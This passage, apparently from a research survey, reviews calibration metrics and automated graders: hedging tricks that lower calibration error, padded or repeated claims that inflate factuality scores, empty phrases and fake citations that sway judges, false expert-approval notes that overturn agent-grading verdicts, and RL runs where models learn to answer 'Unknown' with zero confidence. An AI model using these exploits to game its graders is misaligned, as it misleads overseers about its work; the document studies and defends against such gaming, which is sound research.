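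This trick needs feedback between forecasts, but a simpler one works on a fixed test set. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider questions whose true probabilities are spread between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports these probabilities gives a different number for each question, so every group in the ECE contains a single outcome and the error is at least 1/3. Answering 50% to every question puts all the outcomes in one group, and with 1,000 questions the error is about 0.013. The paper proves that replacing all the forecasts with their average never worsens the score under any calibration measure known before its own, whatever the outcomes.

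*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu et al., 2025) shows that sorting forecasts into bins reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For 1,000 questions and ten bins, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, a rough calculation gives an expected ECE of 0.03 for the honest forecaster and 0.01 for one who always writes 50%.

A measure called U-Calibration rewards exaggerated doubt even when the forecaster gives different numbers to different events. It asks how much worse off people could be if they acted on the forecasts rather than on a single constant number chosen with hindsight. Formally,

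UCal = max over S of [Σ S(xₜ, pₜ) − min over β of Σ S(xₜ, β)],

where xₜ is the outcome (1 or 0), pₜ is the forecast, β is the constant number and S ranges over all proper scoring rules with bounded penalties.

In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) consider T independent events, half with a 20% chance of happening and half with an 80% chance. A forecaster's expected penalty grows like √T if they state these chances, but shrinks exponentially towards zero if they state 40% and 60% instead.

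An honest forecaster can be penalized when someone's threshold for acting is just above the forecast. Suppose there are 1,000 events, and a person acts only if the forecast is above 21%. The honest forecast is 20% for 500 of the events, so this person doesn't act on those. About 100 of the 500 should happen, give or take 9, but sometimes more than 105 do, and then the person would have done better by always acting. A constant forecast of 50% would have led them to always act, so the honest forecaster is penalized. For thresholds even closer to 20%, this happens about half the time. If the forecasts for the 500 events were 40% instead, only people with thresholds of 40% or more would hold back, and they would regret it only if more than 200 of the events happened, which is 11 standard deviations above the average.

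The exaggerated forecasts lead someone with a threshold of 30% to act on 500 events they should have ignored. But the constant forecast of 50% would have led them to act on those events too, so U-Calibration records no loss.

An honest forecaster's penalty is a total over all T events. Per event it falls as 1/√T, so the reward for hedging is small on a long test. But Qiao and Zhao show that this reward persists when the true chances vary a little at random, and when the grader scores only a random subset of the events.

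### Truthful measures and what they cost

For fixed test sets, Hartline and colleagues found an exact remedy, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). The grader splits the forecasts at a random boundary between 0 and 1, adds up the gaps between forecast and outcome on each side, squares the two totals, adds the squares and divides by T². ATB is the average result over all boundaries.

Ordinary binned scores divide each bin's squared total by the bin's size, which is why merging bins lowers the expected error. Without that division, the honest forecaster's expected error is Σ p(1 − p)/T² however the forecasts are grouped, because the variances of independent outcomes add. A forecaster therefore gains nothing by changing the groups, and reporting false probabilities can only increase the expected error.

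However, ATB barely separates informative forecasts from uninformative ones. For a calibrated forecaster, ATB's expected value is the Brier score divided by T, so the two models from the start of this section would get 0.24/T and 0.15/T. These expected values rank the models correctly, but the constant model's score varies by about 0.34/T from one test set to another, nearly four times the gap between the two models. A single test set could therefore easily rank them incorrectly. The proof also requires independent outcomes, which is doubtful for a test with several questions about the same document.

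Lu and colleagues show that a truthful calibration measure stops being truthful when a model states its confidence in an answer it chose, because the model can change the answer and so change what the grader checks. Their correction adds the share of wrong answers, divided by the number of questions n. For an answer with probability q of being right, this turns a variance of q(1 − q) into 1 − q², which always falls as q rises. The correction therefore removes the incentive to give deliberately wrong answers, much as the point for a correct answer does in RLCR. When they compared image classifiers using standard binned calibration error, moving from 5 bins to 2,000 reversed the relation between calibration error and predictive quality, while their truthful measures kept the same trend.

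When outcomes arrive one at a time, the remedies are only approximate. Haghtalab and colleagues score a random subset of the forecasts, so a forecaster can't tell which past errors need repairing. An honest forecaster's penalty is then at most a constant multiple of the lowest possible penalty, but the measure gives no guarantee to people who act on the forecasts. Qiao and Zhao's alternative, subsampled step calibration, does give such a guarantee, but when events aren't independent, its truthfulness depends on some random variation in the true chances. They prove that without such variation, no complete measure can both protect decision-makers and be even roughly truthful.

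*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) shows that no complete and sound calibration measure can be exactly truthful when forecasts are made in sequence, even if the events are independent. Suppose a run of fair coins all land tails, followed by equally many coins that are certain to land heads. Honest forecasts of 50% and then 100% would look badly calibrated, while forecasts of 50% throughout would look perfect. Such histories are so rare that the incentive to lie can be made exponentially small by subtracting an allowance for sampling error from the measure and adding a little of the Brier score. However, the allowance also hides real miscalibration of the same size. One permitted allowance for T forecasts is T^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 forecasts.

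### From forecasters to language models

Foster and Vohra's forecaster must receive each outcome before making the next forecast. A language model with fixed weights that answers test questions separately gets no feedback on its previous answers, so it can't compensate for earlier errors. The theorems on sequences fit better when a system does get this feedback, such as a forecasting model that keeps a record of resolved questions.

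The constant number needs no feedback during the test. A model only has to learn its average accuracy in training and then meet similar questions. The trick in the U-Calibration example doesn't need feedback either, only a grader that uses that measure. (Whether training in fact teaches models to hedge everything is a matter for experiments.)

On harder questions, the constant model's ECE would rise from 0 to 0.2 if its accuracy fell to 40% while it kept writing 60%. But many models that try to separate their likely correct answers from their likely wrong ones would also have a higher ECE on unfamiliar questions, so a rise in ECE doesn't reliably identify a constant model. Resolution is a more direct measure because it is zero for the constant model at any level of accuracy and 0.09 for the varied one. A grader that reports resolution alongside ECE would therefore detect the constant model.

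## Tests that alter a text and watch the grader's score

A scoring rule depends on whether the grader accepts an answer, and we can't work out mathematically what makes a real grader accept one. Researchers usually find out by changing one surface feature of an answer, keeping the factual content the same, and scoring both versions. If the score changes, the grader is reacting to that feature.

Some graders give different verdicts when they grade the same text twice, so the comparison needs a control that measures how often this happens. It also needs a control that checks whether the score moves when the content changes, because a grader that gives every answer 0.8 would pass any test of stability. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites recent findings that language-model judges can give the same verdict after an edit that should change it.

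These tests find weaknesses in the grader that a model could exploit. The experimenters write the altered text themselves, so the tests don't show that a model would find those weaknesses during training.

### Splitting an answer into claims

The standard way to grade long answers is decompose-and-verify scoring. Its best-known form is FActScore, a 2023 method for grading biographies. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) sets out the procedure, which has three steps:

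1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each make one point.
2. Another model checks each claim against a knowledge source, such as Wikipedia, and gives it 1 if the source supports it and 0 if not.
3. The average of these marks is the answer's factual precision.

Later methods change parts of this procedure. SAFE checks claims against search results and includes a recall term to keep very short answers from scoring well. According to *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025), the user picks a number K, and an answer with K supported claims gets full recall. *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes VeriScore as extracting only verifiable claims, leaving out opinions and suggestions, and looking them up with Google Search.

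A model can easily raise an average score by adding trivially true claims. If s of an answer's n claims have support, adding k such claims changes the score from s/n to (s + k)/(n + k). For example, an answer with 6 true claims out of 10 scores 60%, and adding ten trivially true claims raises the score to 80% without correcting any of the four errors. The added claims would also count towards K.

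In an extreme case from *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a biography of Joe Biden that consists of "Biden is a human" ten times can earn perfect factual precision, because the splitting step processes the text piece by piece and doesn't detect the repetition.

They then tested how uninformative and repetitive biographies score, using two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the much older and weaker GPT-2. They wrote a few such biographies by hand, had Mistral generate more in the same style, and fine-tuned both models on them. Mistral's ordinary biographies had a FActScore of 54.0%, its uninformative ones 83.0% and its repetitive ones 78.0%. GPT-2's uninformative biographies scored 82.2%, but its repetitive ones scored only 35.4%, possibly because repetition helps only if the model can first produce a true statement about the person.

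In another test, the researchers took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and appended sentences from the fine-tuned models. With enough of these sentences added, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals.

The models in these tests learned the style from examples, and their training did not use FActScore. A later section covers what happens when developers train a model on factual precision itself.

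### Counting only unique and informative claims

Jiang and colleagues' repair, Core, is a filter that runs after the answer has become a list of claims and before anything checks them. It gives each claim i a weight wᵢ and keeps the set of claims with the largest total weight. In symbols, with xᵢ equal to 1 for a claim that it keeps and 0 for one that it drops, Core maximizes

Σ wᵢxᵢ, subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or the reverse.

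An entailment checker identifies which claims entail each other. A further constraint requires a minimum share of the kept claims to follow from their source sentences, because the splitting step sometimes produces claims that are not in the answer.

Removing duplicates isn't enough, because one copy of "Biden is a human" would survive and score 1 out of 1. The weights deal with that copy. The user, or a language model, lists statements that are true of nearly anyone in the domain, such as "X is a person", "X exists" and "X is famous". The weight of a claim c is then

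w(c) = min over h of −log P(c | h),

where h runs over the list and a trained model estimates the probability of c given h. With natural logarithms, a claim that is 99% likely for any person has a weight of 0.01, and one that is true of one person in a thousand has a weight of 6.9. Core drops claims that follow directly from the list, so "Biden is a human" earns nothing.

The weights also keep a model from earning credit by asserting every possibility. Suppose a model doesn't know how a coin landed and writes that it landed heads and tails. A grader that splits this sentence into two claims would find one of them true and score the answer 50%. Core instead keeps the combined claim, because it is more surprising than the two halves would be if they were independent. That claim is false, so the answer scores 0.

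The table gives Mistral's factual precision (%) without and with Core.

| Topic and method | Ordinary | Uninformative | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.2 | 87.3 → 1.8 |

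In every row, the ordinary answers go from last place to first. The filter lowers their score by 12 points in medicine, and it is weakest in geography, where uninformative text still gets more than half marks. Jiang and colleagues tested Core on the kinds of padding it was built to catch, and they don't claim it stops other kinds. Specific, true and irrelevant claims would still pass unless the user adds a relevance check, which Core allows.

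Newer graders still have this weakness. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that VeriScore credits supported claims even when they are irrelevant or repeated. For methods that produce long answers, filtering for relevance lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on another benchmark, Alpaca-Fact. Because this test changed the grader and kept the texts the same, it measures the undeserved credit existing methods already get, not how much a model could get by deliberately gaming the grader.

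Changing the evidence affected scores even more. Checking the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered the scores of methods with long answers by about 20 points and changed their ranking. Some of that drop surely reflects gaps in Wikipedia rather than false claims.

### Phrases without content

Other graders compare a summary with the document it summarizes and score how well the two agree, usually from 0 to 1. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested six of them. SummaC-Conv relies on an entailment checker and QuestEval on question answering. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained for such comparisons. ChatGPT-DA prompts a language model, here GPT-4o-mini, for a score.

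To find phrases to test, Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the highest-scoring fifth of summaries under each grader. This led them to "the document discusses". They also tried a statement in support of the summary, "The summary entails information in the document."

Replacing a summary with one of these phrases raised the average score by more than 0.2 under SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, even though one of the phrases, "the document discusses", isn't a complete sentence. Appending a phrase to the summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15. In an example chosen for effect, MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

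For comparison, they scored summaries before and after people had corrected factual errors in them. The corrections raised scores by about as much as the appended phrases did, but didn't raise SummaC-Conv's scores at all. Under most graders, adding a random sentence from the source to a faulty summary raised its score at least as much as correcting the error. This trick is more worrying for an honesty specification than the appended phrases, because the added sentence is true and fully supported, and a filter for empty phrases would let it through.

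GPT-4o-mini hardly reacted to the phrases and reliably scored corrected summaries higher. But when the source document contradicted well-known facts, it sometimes judged summaries by those facts instead of the document. It rated a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the document was accurate. The effect is small, but if a specification tells a model to claim only what its sources support, the grader needs to check claims against those sources.

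A grader's behavior on odd text matters for gaming because optimization pressure favors whatever text scores well, however odd. Where gaming is concerned, this is a better answer to the objection that nobody ends a summary with "the document discusses", so the graders never had to score such text. Ramprasad and Wallace answer that people use these graders on all sorts of text.

More recently, *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) also tested whether graders' scores stay the same when summaries of long documents are edited without changing their meaning. The scores from all six graders changed to some degree. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply when legal summaries were paraphrased or condensed.

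Designers can run such tests before they trust a grader. *EditPropBench* (2026), a benchmark for carrying a changed fact through a scientific manuscript, first scores programs built to cheat. One returns the manuscript unchanged, another an empty document, and others insert hedges without making the change. The benchmark sets limits in advance on how high these programs may score.

### Judges that mark down doubt

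A language-model judge handled the empty phrases best, but such judges react to other features of a text. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a set of answers with and without phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently". GPT-4o chose the phrases from the 20 most common expressions of doubt and the 20 most common expressions of certainty in model output, and inserted them into the answers. People then checked the results.

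In the question-answering part, the judge decides whether an answer is correct, given the question and a reference answer. The table shows how often five judges accepted 844 GPT-4 answers that people had marked correct.

| Judge | No phrase | Certainty | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
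| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Four of the five judges gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt, though the size of the penalty varied widely. GPT-4-turbo was slightly more lenient toward such answers. Expressing certainty didn't raise scores either, so plain statements scored best overall.

GPT-4o also accepted fewer wrong answers when they expressed doubt, 11.4% instead of 17.9%. Under the formula from the section on scoring rules, these rates mean that an answer with a 60% chance of being right has a 63% chance of acceptance if it is plain and a 49% chance if it is hedged. Hedging lowers the chance of acceptance at every value of p, so choosing answers by this judge's verdict would remove doubt even where it is warranted, and the reader would lose the same information as with blanket hedging.

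Expressions of doubt swayed GPT-4o less when it had to pick the better of two answers. It chose the right answer 93.3% of the time when neither expressed doubt and 88.3% when only the right one did. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 77.0% and 46.8%. The researchers also had Llama-3-70B compare answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model, where both or neither could be right. The stronger model won 58.6% of the comparisons, but only 22.8% after they added doubt to its answers. Changing the judges' prompts reduced the effect somewhat but didn't eliminate it.

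Human judges showed no such bias. Three groups of three people each graded 100 question-answering examples. One group's examples had no added phrases, another's had phrases expressing certainty, and the third's had phrases expressing doubt. Their accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0%, respectively. A difference of a few points could go undetected in a sample of this size, but one as large as GPT-4o's would have been visible.

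These people had a reference answer, though, so they only had to compare two texts. People who compare answers without a reference behave differently. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews studies in which raters in preference datasets were biased against expressions of uncertainty and were less likely to notice errors in assertive text. It also describes a test of reward models, which learn from such ratings to predict what people will prefer. Giving an otherwise identical answer a higher confidence number raised its score.

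*One Bias After Another* (2026) specifies that a reward model should rank a right answer stated directly highest, followed by a right answer with doubt, a wrong answer with doubt, and a wrong answer stated directly. All the reward models tested favored wrong answers stated directly, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer expressed doubt. A correction to the reward models made them more accurate on hedged right answers and more favorable to doubt in wrong ones. They still preferred direct answers when they could identify the right answer, so the correction didn't simply replace a penalty for doubt with a bonus.

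Doubt and vagueness can have opposite effects on a grader's score. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the preferences of reward models and language-model judges with those of people on altered answers. The models favored the altered versions more than people did, and agreed poorly with people when the answers were vague or full of jargon.

### References to authority

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether fake citations influence a judge's choice between two answers. A language model added a fake citation to one answer in each of 150 pairs, without changing what the answer claimed. They report how often the judge's choice stayed the same with the citation added, and how often it stayed the same when the judge saw an unaltered pair again.

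GPT-4o kept 79% of its choices after the fake citation was added and 93% when asked again without it. The corresponding figures were 66% and 91% for ChatGPT, 87% and 92% for Claude 3.5, and 85% and 86% for GPT-4-Turbo. For GPT-4-Turbo, the citation had no visible effect beyond the judge's ordinary inconsistency. The repetition figures come from a larger set of pairs, so the comparison is approximate. Fake web addresses swayed the judges less than fake books and quotations did.

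The measure counts changes in either direction, so it doesn't prove that the cited answer gained. But in the case studies, judges gave the citation as a reason for their choice. It is uncertain whether a developer would notice the bias by reading a judge's explanations. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that labels saying who had written an answer swayed GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, though neither model acknowledged it. Both ranked answers attributed to experts highest, followed by those attributed to other people, language models, and unknown sources. On a creative-writing benchmark, swapping the "human" and "LLM" labels shifted the verdicts by 16 points for GPT-4o and 22 for Gemini.

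A newer test, from *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), adds invented studies to wrong answers and rewrites right ones in a casual or hedged style. This is a harsh test of a judge, but because it changes two things at once, it can't show which one caused the judge's errors.

A judge that can look things up may still do badly at the narrow task of spotting invented references. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 models online search and asked them to classify 100 references, half of them real. Their average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The best model got 56% by rejecting nearly everything, including 88% of the real references.

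Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, ran the most thorough test of judges with tools. Their judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as moving the contents of a database, and could run code, query the database and open files. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge assessed every case three times without a hint, and the majority verdict counted. It then assessed the case three more times with a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

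The false note overturned up to 40% of previously correct verdicts, and every judge reversed some correct verdicts on all five datasets. In 67% to 75% of their reversals, the two Claude judges investigated much as before and stated the right conclusion, but then sided with the expert. The other two judges more often stopped investigating too soon or invented evidence.

Brown and colleagues mostly placed the note in the judge's instructions, which the graded model doesn't write. When they put it in the middle of the agent's own record, which a model could write, it had roughly half the effect. On four of the five datasets, notes that wrongly reported failure also did more damage than notes that wrongly reported success, and a model gaming its score would report success. So the 40% overstates what a model could gain by claiming an expert's approval, though the gain wouldn't be zero.

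The best defense the researchers tried was a one-line warning that any earlier review might be unreliable. With Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the note overturned 18% of correct verdicts without the warning and 5% with it. The warning also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected, from 30% to 12%. The researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of note to expect, so it may work less well against an unexpected cue.

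## Training experiments that reward stated confidence

Training can only strengthen behavior that a model already sometimes shows, so it may fail to teach the model to state honest confidence numbers, and the model may not exploit a loophole in the reward. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out which rewards produce useful confidence numbers and which lead a model to give up on questions.

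### RLCR compared with rewarding correctness alone

RLCR gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty, so in theory it has no loophole. Damani and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained the model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA-Modified, a version of the HotpotQA dataset, in which each factual question requires information from two paragraphs. Every question in the modified version comes with eight paragraphs, but a third of the questions lack one of the two needed paragraphs and another third lack both. The model reasons about the question, answers it, analyzes what might be wrong and ends with a confidence number. A program accepts the answer only if it exactly matches the reference answer.

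The comparison model started from the same weights, but its training rewarded only correctness, so it was never trained to state its confidence. At test time, the researchers appended an unfinished sentence about confidence to its output and had the model fill in the number.

The table shows results for 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both useful paragraphs present, and average results across six unfamiliar tasks in trivia, math, science and common sense.

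| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | Unfamiliar tasks: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correctness-only model's ECE is 0.37, the same as its share of wrong answers, and its AUROC is 0.50. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get exactly these figures. RLCR lowered the ECE to 0.03. Its accuracy was 0.9 points lower, well within the margin of error of about 3 points.

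Stating 62% confidence for every answer would have given an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.235, compared with RLCR's 0.21. RLCR's stated confidence therefore gives some information about which answers are right, though not much. It gives more on HotpotQA-Modified, where some questions lack evidence. RLCR had an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.19 on that dataset, while stating the best single confidence for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.25.

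The average ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks hides large errors in opposite directions. RLCR answered 12% of the questions in SimpleQA correctly, with an ECE of 0.34, and 91% of those in CommonsenseQA, with an ECE of 0.30. With so few right answers in one set and so few wrong ones in the other, most of the error has to be overconfidence on SimpleQA and underconfidence on CommonsenseQA. If all of it were, the model's average confidence would be about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA. It lowered its confidence on the harder task, but not nearly enough. (The correctness-only model had an ECE of just 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, because there a number close to 100% happens to be nearly right.)

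Most of these gains came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model for the same analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

RLCR also cut the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 in math, and from 0.38 to 0.09 with another model, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 0.36 to 0.23. After training, the model's confidence in different sampled answers to the same unfamiliar question could still add up to more than 100%, although at most one of them could be right.

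### Rewards that teach a model to give up

Damani and colleagues also took their correctness-trained model and trained it further on the Brier penalty alone. It learned to write empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy fell to zero, and its ECE and Brier score became perfect.

Applying the reward only to the analysis and the confidence number prevented this, because training no longer changed how the model answered. Accuracy then stayed at 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08. But the AUROC was only 0.53 and the Brier score was 0.24, so the stated confidence was hardly more informative than a constant 62% would have been.

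Tan and colleagues compared many more rewards in July 2026. Their main model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, less than half the size of Damani's. They trained it on HotpotQA, on their own version of HotpotQA-Modified, and on two sets of math problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K. In HotpotQA-Modified, easy questions have both useful paragraphs, medium ones have one and hard ones have neither. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent after training with six of the rewards.

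| Reward | Modified, easy | Modified, medium | Modified, hard | HotpotQA | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 65.7 | 32.3 | 53.1 |
| Brier alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 65.0 | 31.2 | 51.1 |
| Correctness plus twice Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 65.1 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 64.7 | 27.5 | 0.0 |
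| Correctness plus 0.19 × log score | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 65.4 | 31.4 | 53.3 |

Rewarding calibration alone again reduced accuracy to almost zero, this time on every dataset. In some runs with loopholes, the model ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

When the Brier term is doubled, a model gets more reward on average by giving up on any question it has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. The model roughly followed this pattern on HotpotQA-Modified, losing 54% of its right answers on hard questions, 45% on medium ones and 16% on easy ones. In percentage points, the drop was largest on medium questions, because the model had fewer right answers to lose on hard ones. A developer who looked only at easy questions would have seen a drop of about ten percentage points and might have blamed training noise.

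The incentive doesn't predict the results on the other datasets as well. On BigMath's hard problems, the model succeeded only 32% of the time, yet doubling the Brier term hardly changed that. On DeepMath, the same reward wiped out accuracy even on the easy problems. Tan and colleagues leave open when gaming occurs, but their table suggests that doubling the Brier term does damage where correctness-only training produces lower accuracy. Average accuracy across difficulty levels under that training was about 42% on HotpotQA-Modified and 45% on DeepMath, where the doubling did damage, compared with 66% on HotpotQA and 68% on BigMath, where it didn't. Perhaps a model that can't yet tell its good answers from its bad ones responds to whether answering increases its average reward. Four datasets are too few to establish this.

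Rewards without a loophole mostly kept accuracy within a few points of correctness-only training. The log score became harmless once Tan and colleagues cut its weight to 0.19, as their theory predicts. They describe the accuracies of all the loophole-free rewards as largely similar, but the reward from the theory section that punishes overconfidence most, c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, lowered accuracy on DeepMath's easy problems from 53% to 33%. Giving up is never the best policy under this reward, but for a question with a small chance p of success, an honest answer earns only about p²/2, half as much as under correctness plus Brier. The incentive to work on hard problems may have been too weak.

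Among the loophole-free rewards, those that penalize overconfidence lightly tended to produce more overconfident models than the others did. Training on correctness alone produced the most overconfident models. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many of the model's outputs broke the required format.

### Why one study found gaming where the other didn't

Damani and colleagues also tested a reward that adds the log score to correctness, which favors giving up when the chance of success is below 65%. They first used a guessing game designed to expose the problem. Each prompt showed up to five draws from five options with hidden probabilities, and the model had to predict the next draw. The prompt also mentioned the option of giving an invalid answer, −1, with a confidence of 0. With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B learned to answer −1 on nearly every question, and its accuracy fell to 0.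 When they trained it with RLCR instead, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time.

On HotpotQA, the log-score reward did far less harm. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 63.0% for correctness-only training, and the ECE was 0.07. Damani and colleagues saw no sign of gaming and suggest that many datasets may not lead to it. But Tan and colleagues trained their model with the same reward on almost the same data, and its accuracy on easy questions fell from 62.7% to 20.2%.

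Those figures can be compared almost like for like. Both teams trained on questions with missing paragraphs and took their figures from questions with eight paragraphs, including the two useful ones. The reward weights can't explain the difference either, because both teams gave one point for a right answer and subtracted the full log penalty.

The models and the training setups did differ:

- Damani's model had 7 billion parameters and no earlier instruction training. Tan's had 3 billion, came with instruction training, and first went through a short round of fine-tuning to learn the output format.
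- Damani's team used a learning rate of 0.000001. Tan's used 0.00001 and trained only a small set of added weights, a method that often calls for a higher rate.
- Damani's grader demanded an exact match, while Tan's accepted answers that shared enough words with the reference.

Damani and colleagues think gaming depends on the data and the model's size. The data were very similar here, so size or training setup looks like the better explanation. However, neither team varied these factors one at a time with this reward.

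Damani's test could also have missed some gaming. Damani reports the log-score model's HotpotQA accuracy only for questions with both useful paragraphs, while in Tan's runs accuracy fell by the largest proportion where both were missing. The model's average accuracy of 53.6% on the six unfamiliar tasks rules out a general collapse, but the model could still answer normally when it has the evidence and stop trying to answer correctly when it doesn't.

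### Training on the few numbers a model already writes

A reward without a loophole can still fail if the model never tries the number that would score best. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues studied the confidence numbers that models write before any training with such a reward, which they call the confidence prior. They sampled ten answers per math question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. All three models mostly wrote a few high numbers, whether the answer was right or wrong. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%.

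Reinforcement learning can't easily change this habit, because it learns from the model's own samples. Wang and colleagues treat writing a number as a choice among K values c₁, …, c_K. If the model writes cᵢ with probability πᵢ, then the push that training gives to the model's preference for cᵢ is

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J),

where uᵢ is the expected reward for writing cᵢ, and J is the average expected reward over all the numbers the model might write. A number that the model almost never writes gets almost no push, however good it is.

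Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states its confidence as either 95% or 30%. The expected Brier penalty is 0.63 for stating 95% and 0.21 for stating 30%. If the model states 30% half the time, the training push toward that number is about 0.11. If it states 30% once in a thousand times, the push is about 0.0004, or 250 times weaker. At that rate, if each question is sampled in a group of eight, more than 99% of the groups wouldn't contain 30% at all.

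When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the ECE fell, but the model kept using only a few different confidence values per question. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder math set MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They also report that AUROC didn't rise during training, which is hard to reconcile with their final results, where the average AUROC on math was 0.82 after RLCR and 0.72 for the untrained model. RLCR evidently taught the model to tell right answers from wrong ones somewhat better, even if its confidence values stayed bunched together.

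Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The original model answers each question 50 times. Each answer then gets a new confidence number, halfway between the share of right answers to that question and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30% of the answers to a question are right, the right ones get 65% and the wrong ones 15%, so the average confidence is still 30%.

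Most questions in the data are very easy or very hard for the model, so 61% of these numbers are exactly 0 or 1. CalibSFT therefore draws the same number of examples for each confidence value. The model learns the confidence numbers from all the examples, but learns to reason and answer only from those with correct answers, so it doesn't learn to make mistakes.

Adding this stage before RLCR lowered the average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on math and from 0.31 to 0.18 on general questions. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on math and from 0.69 to 0.71 on general questions, and accuracy rose by almost two points on both. The stage also improved calibration and discrimination for the four other reinforcement learning methods tested. Used alone, it was less reliable and lowered AUROC on general questions from 0.66 to 0.61.

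These results make gaming harder to identify, because a habit that training failed to break can look like gaming. Such a habit better explains why a model states 95% confidence in nearly every answer after training. Under RLCR's reward, that model could score higher by stating more confidence on easy questions than on hard ones.

The format a specification requires for confidence also matters. Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR to write "low", "medium" or "high" instead of a probability. AUROC on math was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for probabilities, so a specification that allows words gives readers a less useful warning.

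### Graders that prefer confident answers

When a reward model prefers higher confidence scores, like those in the previous section, training against it rewards stating a higher score whether or not the answer is better. Damani and colleagues cite *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) as part of the evidence that well-calibrated models tend to become overconfident through reinforcement learning. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* adds stated confidence scores to the reward model's training.

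Overconfidence after training doesn't prove that the grader rewarded confidence. Damani's correctness-only model ended up writing confidence numbers near 100%, although its grader received no confidence numbers.

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B for 750 steps with a reward that was deliberately designed to favor confidence. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user who is wrong. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost 1 for contradicting it, and earned 0.2 for hedging. It could earn up to 0.5 more for words that express certainty. The controls included the untrained model and a copy trained on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers.

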